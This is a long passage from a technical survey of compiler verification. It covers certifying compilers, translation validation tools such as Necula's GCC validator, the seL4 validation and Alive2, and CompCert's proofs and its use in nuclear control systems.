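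The test for the transition from 6 to 3 fails with the old invariants, because the checker has to prove 5 = 3. The test for 3' to 4' still succeeds because it assumes k = 3, so a checker that skipped the analysis proof would accept the wrong program. If the compiler left out the invariant c = 3, the checker would have no information about k and could not prove b + 3 = a + k. If the compiler weakened the invariant to "c = 3 or c = 5", the invariant would be true, but b + 3 = a + k is false when k is 5. A sound checker would reject any certificate for this translation, because the two programs return different numbers.

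### Relations other than equality

In the example, the relational invariants equate variables with the same name, but other optimizations need different relations. One of Rinard's examples is a loop that adds 3 to i and sets g to 2*i while i is less than 24. The compiler removes i, adds 6 to g on each pass and continues while g is less than 48. The relational invariant is 2*i = g', where g' is the value of g in the transformed loop. If the invariant holds before a pass through both loops, it holds afterwards, because 2*(i + 3) = g' + 6. Both loops also end after the same number of passes, because i < 24 exactly when g' < 48.

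Loop unrolling copies the body of a loop to reduce the number of jumps, so one line of the original program can correspond to two lines of the transformed program. Rinard distinguishes the two copies by attaching conditions to the relational invariants. In his example, one copy applies when g is a multiple of 12 and the other when g leaves a remainder of 6 after division by 12.

Pointers make the analysis harder to prove, because an assignment through a pointer may change almost any variable. Rinard and Marinov extended the logic to handle such assignments and proved it sound. In their example, p always holds the address of g, so the compiler replaces an assignment through p with an assignment to g. The certificate includes the invariant that p points to g. The checker must confirm that this is still true after the original assignment, which would overwrite p if p pointed to itself. Here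 p points to g, so the assignment leaves p unchanged. For the optimization that Sun's compiler got wrong, the certificate would have needed the invariant that p does not point to i, which was false.

Rinard designed these proofs for the compiler's intermediate representation. The parser and the code generator remained unchecked, although he thought the proofs could in principle be extended to machine code. He wanted the code generator to be about as simple as a proof checker. Earlier passes, each checked, would do the difficult work, such as assigning variables to registers, until each remaining operation corresponded to a single machine instruction.

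### Certificates for LLVM

Rinard and Marinov worked with small languages. In 2018, Kang, Kim and colleagues applied the method to LLVM in *Crellvm*. They added proof-generating code to four optimization passes. They covered nearly all of register promotion, which moves local variables from memory to registers, and the main algorithm of global value numbering, which finds computations that repeat earlier ones. They also covered parts of loop-invariant code motion, which moves a computation out of a loop if its result never changes, and parts of instruction combining, a large collection of small rewrites.

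Crellvm's certificates list the registers whose values may differ between the source and output programs. All other registers must hold the same value in both. Suppose x equals a + 1 and the compiler replaces y := x + 2 with y := a + 3. The certificate carries the fact x = a + 1 forward from the line that computes x, and specifies the arithmetic rule that turns (a + 1) + 2 into a + 3. At the rewritten line, the checker first adds y to the list because the two programs compute it with different instructions. It then applies the rule, finds that the values are equal, and removes y from the list.

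Kang and colleagues compiled 5.3 million lines of C, including standard benchmarks and open-source projects such as Python and Emacs, and checked each translation:

| Pass | Lines of compiler code covered | Lines added to generate proofs | Translations | Unsupported | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register promotion | 568 | 213 | 77,000 | 11,000 | 10 |
| Global value numbering | 1,092 | 440 | 366,000 | 8,000 | 453 |
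| Loop-invariant code motion | 706 | 286 | 168,000 | 25,000 | 0 |
| Instruction combining | 702 | 1,357 | 1,594,000 | 529,000 | 0 |

The checker accepted 74% of the 2.2 million translations. It could not handle another 26%, mostly because they contained vector operations, which the formal description of LLVM's language did not cover. Kang and colleagues traced all 463 rejections to compiler bugs. One known bug caused 158, and three new ones caused the rest. They found a fourth new bug when they tried to prove one of the checker's rules, which they had modelled on LLVM's reasoning, and discovered that it was false.

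The four new bugs, two of which were the same mistake in different places, had gone unnoticed for seven or eight years. One bug in register promotion affected a loop that read a variable before writing 42 to it. The value read was undefined in the first pass and 42 in every later pass, but LLVM treated it as undefined throughout. The benchmark that triggered the bug never used the value, so it still ran correctly, and testing its output could not have revealed the error. The checker found the bug because it checks the reasoning behind a translation as well as the result.

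Kang and colleagues proved the checker correct in Coq, with about 19,000 lines of proof for 3,000 lines of checker, and found several bugs in it as they did so. They did not prove its 202 arithmetic rules. Users also have to trust the formal description of LLVM's language, which simplifies how memory works, and a tool that checks whether the proof-generating version of LLVM produces the same code as the ordinary version.

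Added up over all processors, the original passes took about four minutes, checking the certificates took 49 hours, and reading and writing the files took another 73. Kang and colleagues had not tuned the system for speed. The whole experiment took about three hours on 96 hardware threads. They suggest that programmers use the ordinary compiler day to day and run the checker occasionally.

### Cogent and its chain of proofs

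Crellvm's certificates cover optimizations within one language, while *COGENT* (O'Connor, Rizkallah and colleagues, 2016) certifies a translation from one language to another. Cogent is a functional language for systems code such as file systems. Its compiler produces C code, a definition of the program as a mathematical function in the proof assistant Isabelle, and a proof that the C code refines this function. A person can then prove properties of the function, which is far easier than reasoning about C, and the refinement proof guarantees that these properties also hold for the C code.

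The C code and the mathematical function are too different to compare directly, so the proof proceeds in six steps, starting from C:

1. The C code, as Isabelle represents it, corresponds to a simpler functional description of the same operations.
2. This description always terminates and refines the Cogent program, understood as code that overwrites memory.
3. The Cogent program gives the same result if it computes new values and never overwrites old ones.
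4. The result also stays the same if its functions work for many types, as in the source, instead of having a separate copy for each type.
5. The Cogent program, which Isabelle has so far treated as a syntax tree, computes the same values as an ordinary Isabelle function.
6. This function equals a more readable one that closely resembles the Cogent source.

O'Connor and colleagues proved the third and fourth steps by hand, once for the whole Cogent language. For each program, the compiler generates proofs of the other four steps, which serve as a certificate for that compilation.

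The third step depends on Cogent's type system. Suppose a function changes one byte in a buffer and returns the buffer. Mathematically, the function produces a new buffer, while the C code overwrites the old one. The difference would matter only if the program read the old buffer afterwards. Cogent's linear types require a program to use each such object exactly once, so the compiler rejects a program that uses the old buffer again.

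O'Connor and colleagues used Cogent to build two complete Linux file systems, one of their own design for flash memory and one that implements ext2, a standard Linux format. Cogent has no loops or recursion, which keeps the proofs simple and ensures that every program terminates. Programmers call C functions to run loops and to handle data structures such as arrays. The certificate holds only if these functions behave as specified, which someone has to prove separately.

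The tool that translates C into Isabelle's representation is also unverified, and the C code still needs compiling. The certifying compiler writes the Isabelle function, so a bug could make this function differ from what the programmer wrote. Anyone who proves the properties they need about that function is still protected, because the certificate links the same function to the C code.

### Proof generators and rejected optimizations

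Each optimization needs code to generate its proofs. Marinov expected this to be manageable, because compiler developers know why an optimization is correct and can turn their argument into a procedure. Proofs for constant propagation need little more than replacing equals with equals, while proofs for algebraic simplification need many rules of algebra. Crellvm's figures fit this. Three of its passes needed about 4 lines of proof-generation code for every 10 lines of compiler code, but instruction combining needed 19. Kang and colleagues did not think certificates were the most efficient choice for such small rewrites and recommended methods based on SMT solvers. Alive2, for example, compares source and output without the compiler's help, so the compiler needs no proof generator.

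A checker can also reject a correct optimization, sometimes because the certificate is faulty. Kang and colleagues ported Crellvm to a newer version of LLVM in two days, but the checker then rejected a translation because its certificate was incomplete. Finding and fixing the problem took one person five days. In other cases, the checker is too limited. Marinov's checker cannot handle inlining, which replaces a procedure call with the procedure's body, because it expects both programs to reach their calls together. Crellvm's checker compares the programs line by line and cannot handle loop unrolling. Developers can extend a checker, as they did with Axon's, which at first rejected some correct certificates (Rinard, 2026, *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development*). But Marinov warns that adding a special check for every optimization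 would make the checker as large as the compiler.

Rinard argues in his 1999 report that credible compilation makes compilers easier to develop, because an optimization no longer has to be correct for every program. He imagines a developer who hurriedly writes a complex optimization that makes important programs much faster but sometimes produces wrong code. This would be unacceptable in an ordinary compiler, but a credible compiler can use the optimization wherever its certificate passes the check and discard the result elsewhere. The developer can also use a failed check to identify which pass went wrong and on which program.

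Rinard and Marinov argue that production compilers are already very reliable, but only through years of testing, and that developers become reluctant to change them. With certificates, developers could release less reliable compilers sooner and accept optimizations from people they do not know.

This argument is sound, but it requires the compiler to check every translation before using it. Crellvm was far too slow for that, so although it helped LLVM's developers find bugs, users continued to run unchecked optimizations. Discarding every translation that the checker did not accept would have removed about a quarter of them, although the checker had found an actual fault in only 463. The argument also works only for steps that a compiler can skip. If a compiler cannot certify its translation into C or machine code, it cannot use the untranslated program instead.

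## Translation validation, which checks the output without the compiler's help

Crellvm needed proof-generating code in every LLVM pass it covered, and someone had to maintain that code. Translation validation requires no changes to the compiler. The validator tries to show that the compiled program refines the source program, using only those two programs. Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed this in *Translation Validation* (1998) as an alternative to verified compilers. Even a small change to a verified compiler means redoing its proof, and they thought this discouraged developers from improving it.

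Their validator has two parts. An analyzer compares the source program and the compiled program, and produces either a proof that the translation is correct or a counterexample, meaning a run where the two behave differently. A simple checker then confirms the proof, which is a certificate produced by the validator instead of the compiler. In credible compilation, the compiler can supply the simulation relation because it chose the register for each variable and rewrote each loop. A validator has to infer the relation from the two programs.

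No algorithm can determine for every pair of programs whether one correctly translates the other. Pnueli and colleagues could check their compiler's translations because they knew what its output looked like. The compiler translated SIGNAL, a language for systems that continuously react to inputs, into C. A SIGNAL program describes one step of the system, and the C code performs one step on each pass through an endless loop.

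The example program reads a number, outputs it and counts down to 1 before it reads the next. The inputs 3 and 5 produce the outputs 3, 2, 1, 5, 4 and so on. In SIGNAL, the input variable has no value in a step that reads nothing, whereas the C variable keeps its old value. The C code therefore has a Boolean variable that is true only in steps that read an input. The validator compares the programs once per pass, just after the output. The SIGNAL input must equal the C variable if the Boolean is true, and must have no value otherwise. All code from this compiler has the same layout, so the validator can construct this relation and the necessary invariant automatically. If a compiler rearranges loops and branches, the validator has much less information to construct them from.

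### Inferring the relation for GCC

Necula (2000) tried the idea on GCC in *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler*. He had GCC write out its intermediate representation after each pass, and his validator compared each version of the program with the one before. Two versions count as equivalent if they make the same function calls and return the same result, with the same memory contents at each call and at the return.

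The validator first removes superficial differences. It replaces each stretch of code that has no branches with a formula for its effect. These two pieces of code look different:

```
a := 4             p := n * 4
b := n + a         q := n + 4
c := n * a         r := q - p
d := n + a         return r
e := d - c
return e
```

Both become "return (n + 4) - (n * 4)", so it no longer matters that the compiler renamed variables, reordered instructions or dropped a repeated addition.

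Next, the validator follows both programs from the start. At each branch in the source, it must decide whether the compiler kept the branch, reversed it or removed it. It guesses from clues such as whether the two conditions are similar and whether the code around them calls the same functions. Another clue is the serial number GCC gives each instruction, which usually stays the same through a pass. Each match produces equations that must hold if the programs are equivalent.

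The validator then solves these equations, working backwards through the program. In Necula's example, a loop writes g*i + 3 to a[i] for each i from 0 upwards. The compiler avoids the multiplication by keeping the value in a register, r2, which starts at 3. On each pass it adds s, a copy of g that it made before the loop. Without the loop tests, the two versions are:

```
original loop           transformed loop
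a[i] := g*i + 3         a[r0] := r2
i := i + 1              r0 := r0 + 1
                        r2 := r2 + s
```

The writes match if i = r0 and g*i + 3 = r2 at the start of a pass. Both equations must also hold at the start of the next pass, where the second becomes g*(i + 1) + 3 = r2 + s. Subtracting the original equation gives a third requirement, g = s. All three equations hold when the programs enter the loop, because i and r0 are 0, r2 is 3 and s is a copy of g. The validator has found the relation a certifying compiler would have supplied.

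This reasoning assumes that a write to a[i] never changes g, which could be false if i ran past the end of the array. GCC makes the same assumption, and the validator must share such assumptions to validate GCC's optimizations.

Necula ran the validator while GCC compiled the Linux kernel, with 2,627 functions, and its own source code, with 5,909. The results for GCC's source code were:

| Pass | Branches not matched | Equations not proved | Time (minutes) |
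|---|---|---|---|
| Branch optimization | 1.2% | 1.3% | 8.4 |
| Common subexpression elimination | 1.5% | 3.5% | 7.3 |
| Loop optimization | 3.0% | 3.2% | 17.3 |
| Register allocation | 0% | 0.1% | 9.9 |
| Instruction scheduling | 0% | 0.01% | 8.8 |

Validating a pass took about four times as long as the pass itself, or about eight times as long including writing and reading the files. The validator had about 10,500 lines of code, roughly as many as a typical GCC pass.

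Every unmatched branch or unproved equation raises an alarm, and a person has to find out whether the compiler or the validator is at fault. For some optimizations, about 10% of functions caused a false alarm. One wrong guess about a branch could produce many false equations, and the validator could not follow some of GCC's loop unrolling. It detected two known bugs in an older version of GCC, but the alarm for one of them came with three false alarms, in a program of only 100 lines. Necula thought that compilers should ideally help by recording how the branches in their output relate to the source, and such a record would be part of a certificate.

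### From verified C to machine code

False alarms are less of a problem when the goal is to validate one important program, because people can work through them individually. One such program is seL4, a microkernel (a small operating-system kernel). Researchers had proved in Isabelle that its roughly 9,500 lines of C code meet its specification. The proof was more than 200,000 lines long but didn't cover the compiler.

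In *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (2013), Sewell, Myreen and Klein extended the seL4 proof's guarantee to the kernel's machine code. They had tried compiling the kernel with CompCert, a verified C compiler that uses translation validation for some passes. But CompCert's definition of C might differ from the one in the seL4 proof, especially where the kernel deliberately departs from the C standard, so they used unmodified GCC and checked its output.

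Their method translates the C code and the machine code into the same simple form, a graph whose nodes assign values, test conditions or call functions. On the C side, it starts from the description of the code that the seL4 proof uses, and Sewell and colleagues proved in Isabelle that the graph refines this description. On the other side, a decompiler turns each piece of machine code into a mathematical function. For example, GCC compiles a C function that averages two unsigned integers into an addition and a shift by one bit to the right. From these instructions, the decompiler derives

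avg(r0, r1) = (r1 + r0) >>> 1

and a theorem, checked by the proof assistant HOL4, that the instructions compute this function on an ARM processor. The theorem relies on a detailed formal model of the processor. A further tool, which has no correctness proof, converts the function into a graph.

The validator then uses two SMT solvers to compare the graphs, one function at a time. If the solvers confirm that a loop can run only a few times, the validator considers each pass separately. For other loops, it looks for a point in each version that the two versions reach in step, and for equations between their variables at that point. It then proves by induction that the equations hold on every visit. The first plausible set of equations worked for 33 of the kernel's 43 loops, while the hardest loop took 84 attempts.

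The validator can also use what the seL4 proof has established, for example that the C code never follows a null pointer or overflows a signed integer. It needs to compare the programs only where the source is safe, as in Leroy's definition of refinement.

Sewell and colleagues tested two of GCC's optimization levels:

| | Level 1 (-O1) | Level 2 (-O2) |
|---|---|---|
| Functions compared | 260 | 225 |
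| Proved | 234 | 145 |
| Failed | 0 | 18 |
| Aborted | 26 | 62 |
| Time for the proofs | 59 min | 4 h 23 min |

At level 1, 21 of the 26 aborted functions access the hardware directly, and the original proof doesn't cover them either. Two others contain hardware operations, and three have nested loops. At level 2, GCC copied hardware operations into many more functions, and most of the outright failures came from its changes to loops.

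Level 1 makes the kernel 15–20% slower than level 2. Gerwin Klein (2015) wrote on the project's mailing list that normal production builds used level 2, which had no proof yet. The Trustworthy Systems project page *Proving compilation correctness* reports that researchers have more recently developed a version for 64-bit RISC-V processors.

The validation found no bugs in GCC, but it removed some software from the trusted computing base. The seL4 proof uses the same unverified tool as Cogent to translate C into Isabelle's representation. If that tool misread the C code, the seL4 proof would be about the wrong program, but the validation would expose the error because GCC's output would not match that program. Users now have to trust the validator, the SMT solvers and the processor model instead. *Formal Replay of Translation Validation for Highly Optimised C* (2014) describes work on repeating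 the check inside Isabelle to reduce reliance on the solvers.

Sewell and colleagues also had to change the kernel's source code slightly. For instance, they removed the unused bytes that C compilers insert between the fields of a data structure, because the compiler may fill them with any values. The developers of a general-purpose compiler can't ask every user to make such changes.

### Refinement with poison values

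They also can't assume that every program is free of undefined behaviour. LLVM's intermediate representation has more than one kind. Division by zero is immediate undefined behaviour, after which the program may do anything. Shifting a number by too many bits instead returns "poison", a value that marks the result as meaningless. Arithmetic on poison also returns poison. The program's behaviour becomes undefined only if it uses poison where it needs a definite value, for example to decide a branch.

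Poison gives the compiler more freedom to move code. Suppose a loop contains a shift, and the compiler moves it in front of the loop so that the shift runs only once. If the loop runs zero times, the program performs a shift that the source never performed. The result may be poison, but this is harmless because nothing uses it. A division moved the same way could crash the program.

A definition of refinement for LLVM has to distinguish these cases. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, whose tool Trivet uses language models to write refinement proofs, give the following one. The compiled function refines the source function if, for every input:

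- where the source has immediate undefined behaviour, the compiled function may do anything;
- where the source returns poison, the compiled function may return any value, including poison, but must not have immediate undefined behaviour;
- where the source returns an ordinary value, the compiled function must return the same value, without immediate undefined behaviour.

Suppose a compiler replaces (x·2)/2 with x, where x is a signed 8-bit number between -128 and 127. In ordinary machine arithmetic, a result outside this range wraps around, so 64·2 gives -128 instead of 128. C leaves signed overflow undefined, and LLVM can express this with a flag that makes the multiplication return poison if it overflows.

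| x | x·2 with wrapping | (x·2)/2 with wrapping | (x·2)/2 with overflow undefined | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 126 | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| 64 | -128 | -64 | poison | 64 |
| 100 | -56 | -28 | poison | 100 |
| -64 | -128 | -64 | -64 | -64 |
| -65 | 126 | 63 | poison | -65 |

If overflow wraps, replacing (x·2)/2 with x is wrong, because for x = 64 the source returns -64 and the compiled function returns 64. If overflow is undefined, the replacement is right. Both functions return x for x from -64 to 63, and for every other x the source returns poison, so the compiled function may return any value. The reverse replacement would be wrong with overflow undefined, because for x = 64 the source returns 64 and the compiled function returns poison.

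### How Alive2 checks LLVM

Alive2 automates this reasoning for LLVM. Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Alive2*, describe how it turns both functions into logical formulas and asks the SMT solver Z3 for an input that violates refinement. Each variable becomes a pair of formulas, one for its value and one that is true if the variable is poison. If x itself is an ordinary number, the two versions of the example lead to these questions:

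```
wrapping:             is there an x with (x*2)/2 ≠ x?
                      yes, for example x = 64
overflow undefined:   is there an x with -64 ≤ x ≤ 63 and (x*2)/2 ≠ x?
                      no
```

With 8 bits of input, a checker could try all 256 values. A function with two 64-bit arguments has 2^128 possible inputs, which is too many to try, so the solver has to analyze the formulas instead.

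Branches become "if-then-else" expressions. One of Lopes and colleagues' examples is a function that returns 4a if a + a = 0 and the last bit of b otherwise. Three formulas describe it:

```
value:       if a + a = 0 then 4*a else (last bit of b)
poison:      if a + a = 0 then false else (b is poison)
undefined:   a is poison
```

The third formula reflects the rule that branching on poison is immediate undefined behaviour. (The full formulas also cover "undef", a value for uninitialized memory that may differ each time the program reads it. If x is undef, x + x can be odd, so a compiler may not replace 2·x with it. LLVM has since deprecated undef.)

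Alive2 represents memory as an array of bytes. Memory is hard for the solver because a pointer may refer to any of several objects. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021) explain in *An SMT Encoding of LLVM's Memory Model* that the validator must consider every object in use at that moment unless it has other information.

To handle loops, Alive2 copies the body of each loop a fixed number of times in both functions, instead of looking for a relation as Necula's validator does. It ignores any run that would need more passes, which leaves loop-free formulas that the solver can compare directly. The number of copies has to suit the optimization. If a compiler uses vector instructions to do 32 passes of a loop at once, for example, Alive2 must copy the original body 64 times to cover two passes of the new loop.

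Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's own unit tests and reported 47 new bugs, 28 of which developers had fixed by the time of publication. Some were ordinary programming mistakes. Others arose because LLVM's documentation was vague and developers interpreted it differently. For instance, it did not specify how poison affects "select", an instruction that picks one of two values. Lopes and colleagues identified at least five possible rules and found that different parts of LLVM followed different ones, which led to miscompiled programs. The developers had to agree on a rule before anyone could fix the code. Altogether, the project contributed eight changes to LLVM's language reference.

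LLVM's developers now use Alive2 to check proposed optimizations. Others have built similar tools. *GCC Translation Validation* (2022) describes a small validator that found a few bugs in GCC. *Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend*, by Berger, Briles and colleagues, extends the approach to the part of LLVM that generates code for 64-bit ARM processors. Researchers also validate tensor programs, the array computations in neural networks.

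### What a failed or passed check means

When Alive2 reports a counterexample, developers can work through the input by hand and see where the functions differ. The cause is usually a compiler bug, but it may be a disagreement about what the language means. One unresolved case concerned NaN, the floating-point value for an undefined result, which has several bit patterns. A program can reinterpret an integer's bits as a floating-point number and then back as an integer. LLVM's developers had not agreed on whether this must preserve the original bits when they represent NaN. Under either rule, some LLVM optimization is wrong. Alive2 had to use one of the rules, so whether it reports a given optimization depends partly on that choice.

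Other failures don't show whether the translation is wrong. They occur when the solver runs out of time or memory, and often when a function uses features that Alive2 doesn't fully support. In 2021 it supported only 54 of 258 special built-in operations in LLVM. It treats any other as a call to an unknown function, which may return anything and change any part of memory. If the solver then finds a counterexample, Alive2 tests whether it depends on this unknown behaviour. If it doesn't, the bug is real. Otherwise, Alive2 lists the unsupported features instead of reporting a bug. It skips functions with features it can't approximate in this way, such as function pointers.

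Lopes and colleagues designed Alive2 this way because they wanted no false alarms. Necula's validator raised an alarm whenever it failed to prove equivalence, which left its users with many alarms to investigate. LLVM's developers can take a report from Alive2 seriously, but the absence of a report doesn't prove that a translation is correct.

Alive2 is not a sound checker for programs with loops, because with a bound of 8 it might approve a faulty translation of a loop that goes wrong only on its hundredth pass. It also does not cover infinite loops or optimizations that work across several functions. Each check applies to only one size of number, so the result for 8-bit numbers does not establish that replacing (x·2)/2 with x is right for 32-bit numbers, although a separate run could. Liao and colleagues list the bounded loops, fixed sizes and timeouts as Alive2's main weaknesses. In their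 tests, it timed out on 10 of 30 correct translations without loops.

seL4's validator uses induction for loops, so its proofs cover any number of passes. But the induction works only if the validator finds two points that the programs reach in step, which is why it failed on many of the loops that GCC had restructured. Alive2 can handle such loops up to its bound.

### Comparing Gödel numbers

All these validators must search for a proof or a counterexample, and the search can fail. *Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers* (Silva and Pereira, 2025) avoids this search by computing one number from the source program and another from the compiled program, then testing whether they are equal. The method is named after Kurt Gödel, the logician who encoded formulas as numbers.

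Each position in a program corresponds to a prime number (2, 3, 5 and so on), and each kind of symbol has a code that serves as the exponent. If the codes for a, + and b are 4, 3 and 7, the expression a + b becomes

2^4 · 3^3 · 5^7 = 16 · 27 · 78,125 = 33,750,000.

Every whole number above 1 has only one prime factorization, so different expressions have different numbers. In Silva and Pereira's compiler, Charon, a return statement has the code 19, and so does the pair of instructions that Charon translates it into. The source and output therefore have the same number if the output contains exactly the instructions that the source requires, in the same order and with the same data flow between them.

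Silva and Pereira developed the method to counter an attack that Ken Thompson described in 1984. In that attack, a malicious compiler inserts a back door into the program that handles logins. It also detects when it is compiling a new version of itself and inserts the malicious code again, so nobody can find the attack by reading the compiler's source. The extra instructions would change the compiled program's Gödel number.

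The method works only for a compiler that translates each construct in a fixed way. If an optimization deletes an unused division or reorders two statements, the numbers differ even though the program still does the same thing. The validators for GCC and LLVM are designed to check such changes. Charon also accepts only a subset of C, without pointer arithmetic or recursion, and produces an intermediate representation whose instructions correspond one-to-one with those of a RISC-V processor. The numbers grow exponentially with program size, though Silva and Pereira keep them manageable by writing them as products of prime powers. Users must still trust the encoding rules and the software that applies them, including the compiler that built that software.

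## CompCert, a compiler proved once and checked where proof is hard

Certificates and validators require a separate check for each compilation, and any of these checks can fail. CompCert, a C compiler for critical software, mostly avoids such checks. Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France began work on it in 2005 and wrote a correctness proof that covers every program it successfully compiles. The proof assistant Rocq checks the proof when someone builds CompCert from source. CompCert can then compile any number of programs without producing certificates.

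### The theorem and its conditions

The CompCert manual states the theorem for a source program S and compiled code C:

if the compiler turns S into C without reporting an error, then the observable behaviour of C improves on one of the allowed observable behaviours of S.

Observable behaviour includes a program's input and output, its accesses to volatile variables (which C programs use to communicate with hardware), and whether and how it ends. It does not include running time or memory use, so the theorem does not guarantee that the compiled program meets a deadline or fits in memory.

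Like refinement for safe programs, "improves on" allows for undefined behaviour. If S executes an undefined operation, C does not have to match it from that point on.

The theorem also doesn't cover the whole path from text file to executable. S is the syntax tree CompCert builds after reading, type-checking and simplifying the source text. C is a data structure describing assembly code, which other software must turn into machine code. According to the manual, the proof covers about 90% of the compiler's algorithms, including all optimizations.

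### Fifteen proofs in a chain

CompCert translates S into C in 15 passes, using 8 intermediate languages. Each language has a formal definition of what its programs do. Each pass has its own proof, and the 15 proofs together give the theorem.

The proof for a pass typically uses a simulation relation, as a certificate in credible compilation does. But it has to cover every program the pass might receive, so it follows the structure of the language. For example, the proof that CompCert compiles a + b correctly assumes that it compiles a and b correctly and then deals with the addition.

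For the back end, which produces the assembly code, Leroy proved that C can do whatever a safe S does. This is easier to prove than refinement because the proof can follow an execution of S step by step, but it would still allow C to have other behaviours. He ruled these out by separately proving that the assembly code is deterministic, meaning it can respond to the same inputs in only one way. If S has behaviour B, C can have it too, and since C has only one behaviour, that behaviour must be B.

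By 2009, the project had taken about three person-years and produced 42,000 lines of Rocq code. The compilation algorithms made up 14% of this and the language definitions 10%. The remaining 76% was proof, more than five lines for each line of the compilation algorithms. Leroy found that many simple translations, which textbooks treat as obvious, were surprisingly hard to prove correct.

### How CompCert checks register allocation

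CompCert's developers did not prove every part of the compiler directly. The intermediate code can use any number of variables, but a processor has only a few registers. The compiler therefore has to decide which variables share a register and which to "spill", or move to the stack in memory. Two variables can share a register if the program never needs both values at once.

The usual method treats register allocation as a graph-colouring problem. Each variable is a node, an edge connects two variables that the program needs at the same time, and the colours are registers. A good colouring is hard to find but easy to check, because checking only means confirming that no edge connects two nodes of the same colour. CompCert therefore used unproved code to find a colouring and a verified checker to check it.

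Spilling was still part of the proof, so CompCert used a very simple strategy, storing a spilled variable after every assignment and reloading it before every use. This was good enough for PowerPC processors, which have many registers, but not for x86 processors, which have few. In *Validating Register Allocation and Spilling*, Rideau and Leroy (2010) built a verified validator for all of register allocation, so they could use a better strategy without having to prove it correct.

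Suppose a function receives x in register r1 and y in r2, returns its result in r1, and has no other registers. After the first addition below, it still needs x, y and z, so the allocator saves x in a stack slot, s, and reloads it later:

```
source          compiled          must hold before this line
                s  := r1          x = r1, y = r2
z := x + y      r1 := r1 + r2     x = s, x = r1, y = r2
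w := z * y      r2 := r1 * r2     x = s, z = r1, y = r2
                r1 := s           x = s, w = r2
v := w - x      r1 := r2 - r1     x = r1, w = r2
return v        return r1         v = r1
```

The allocator also supplies a small certificate, a map that links each compiled instruction to its source instruction. The validator first checks that linked instructions perform the same operation and that every additional instruction only copies a value.

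It then works out the equations in the right-hand column, starting from the last line. The two return statements give the same result if v = r1. The subtractions make this true if their operands are equal, which requires w = r2 and x = r1. The line above copies s into r1, so before that line the requirement x = r1 becomes x = s. The validator continues up to the first line, where the requirements are x = r1 and y = r2. Both hold when the function starts, so the validator accepts the translation.

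Now suppose the allocator omits the instructions that save and reload x. For x = 2 and y = 3, the source returns 5·3 - 2 = 13, but the compiled code returns 5·3 - 5 = 10. The validator works backwards and finds that x = r1 must hold after the addition. But the addition has overwritten r1 with z, so the validator rejects the translation.

When the code contains a loop, the validator repeats the process until it finds no new equations. It also accounts for overlapping registers, as on x86 processors, where a write to a 32-bit register can change part of a 64-bit one. The validator ignores equations about uninitialized local variables at the start of the function, because a source program that read such a variable before giving it a value would have undefined behaviour.

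The validator has 350 lines of code, and its proof takes 900. The proof for CompCert's original register allocation and spilling took 4,300 lines, even though it left out the colouring algorithm. With a later proof of that algorithm by other researchers, the total exceeds 10,000 lines. The validator's proof is shorter because it only has to show that each instruction preserves the equations. The proof doesn't depend on how the allocator chose the registers, so developers can try a different strategy without changing it.

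In Rideau and Leroy's tests, the validator raised no false alarms, found several mistakes in one of their spilling strategies, and added only 6% to total compilation time. Crellvm's checks were far slower, but they covered many kinds of optimization, while this validator handles only one.

The disadvantage is that CompCert stops with an error if the check fails, because a compiler cannot skip register allocation as it could an optimization. According to a post on register allocation from Inria, the French research institute where Leroy worked, this could frustrate users, although they would never receive wrong code.

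### What testing and an audit found

Yang and colleagues included CompCert in their random tests of C compilers. The first miscompilation they found was in this function:

```
int bar (unsigned x) {
  return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

In C, 1 && x is a signed number, either 0 or 1, so the function should always return 1. CompCert 1.6 compiled it to code that returned 0. This bug and five similar ones were in the unproved part of the compiler that prepared the syntax tree. Partly in response, Leroy's team extended the proof to cover conversions between number types.

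Another problem was in the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which did not limit the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert could therefore produce an instruction that does not exist. The assembler rejected it, so no wrong code resulted.

Yang and colleagues found bugs in the optimizations of every compiler they tested except CompCert. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which they could not find a miscompilation.

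CompCert has fewer optimizations that could go wrong, which may partly explain this, but even with optimization turned off, the tests found two miscompilations in GCC and nine in LLVM. A more serious limitation is that the test programs contained no floating-point numbers, recursion or function pointers, so the tests reveal little about how CompCert handles them.

Monniaux and Boulmé later examined everything in CompCert that the proof does not cover. They found no serious problem in Rocq or in its extraction tool, which translates the compiler from Rocq's language into OCaml, an ordinary programming language. Most of the bugs they describe were in the last steps before the assembler:

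- When CompCert wrote out certain rarely used multiply-and-add instructions, it put the operands in the wrong order.
- On four types of processor, a built-in operation that copies blocks of memory could use its registers incorrectly. The program compiled without any warning, but the code was wrong.
- On several processors, the formal description omitted some of the registers that an operation overwrites.

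Omitting these registers apparently never led to wrong code, because CompCert did not keep lasting values in them. But a developer could have added an optimization that kept such values there, and Rocq would have accepted its proof even though the compiled programs were wrong.

### CompCert in nuclear power plants

TELEPERM XS is a digital control system for nuclear power plants, made by the French company Framatome. Its tasks include shutting down a reactor safely. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes how engineers program it by drawing diagrams in which lines carry signals between ready-made blocks, such as adders and switches. A generator turns each diagram into C code, and CompCert compiles the code for ARM processors.

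Nuclear standards require protection against errors that such tools might introduce. CompCert's proof provides this protection for compilation. The code generator has no proof, so Framatome checks its output with a program that shares no code with the generator. The checker confirms that the C code contains exactly the blocks and connections in the diagram, and that the code runs each block after the blocks it depends on. The diagram often allows several orders, and the checker accepts any of them. This is translation validation for a restricted kind of program, and the compiler runs only if the check succeeds.

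Framatome avoids all CompCert extensions that have no proof, and it still tests the complete system. The verified steps matter because engineers run simulations and formal checks on the diagrams, and those results are useful only if the machine code behaves as the diagrams do.

The generated code spends much of its time copying signals, which are small data structures. CompCert compiles these copies poorly because its optimizations do not change the built-in copying operation. The register bug that Monniaux and Boulmé reported was also in the unproved code that turns this operation into instructions.

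Berard and Kreckel addressed both problems in Chamois-CompCert, an experimental version of the compiler. Untrusted code finds and merges neighbouring copies, and a verified checker confirms the result. A new pass, with its own proof, then breaks each copy into pieces that correspond directly to machine instructions. On 82 processors from a real control system, the function that distributes input signals ran 1.64 times as fast on average. Sorting the variables in the generated C code raised this to 1.90. The change also replaced complicated unproved code with a much simpler translation. Framatome has not yet adopted it in the product.

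### Costs and replies

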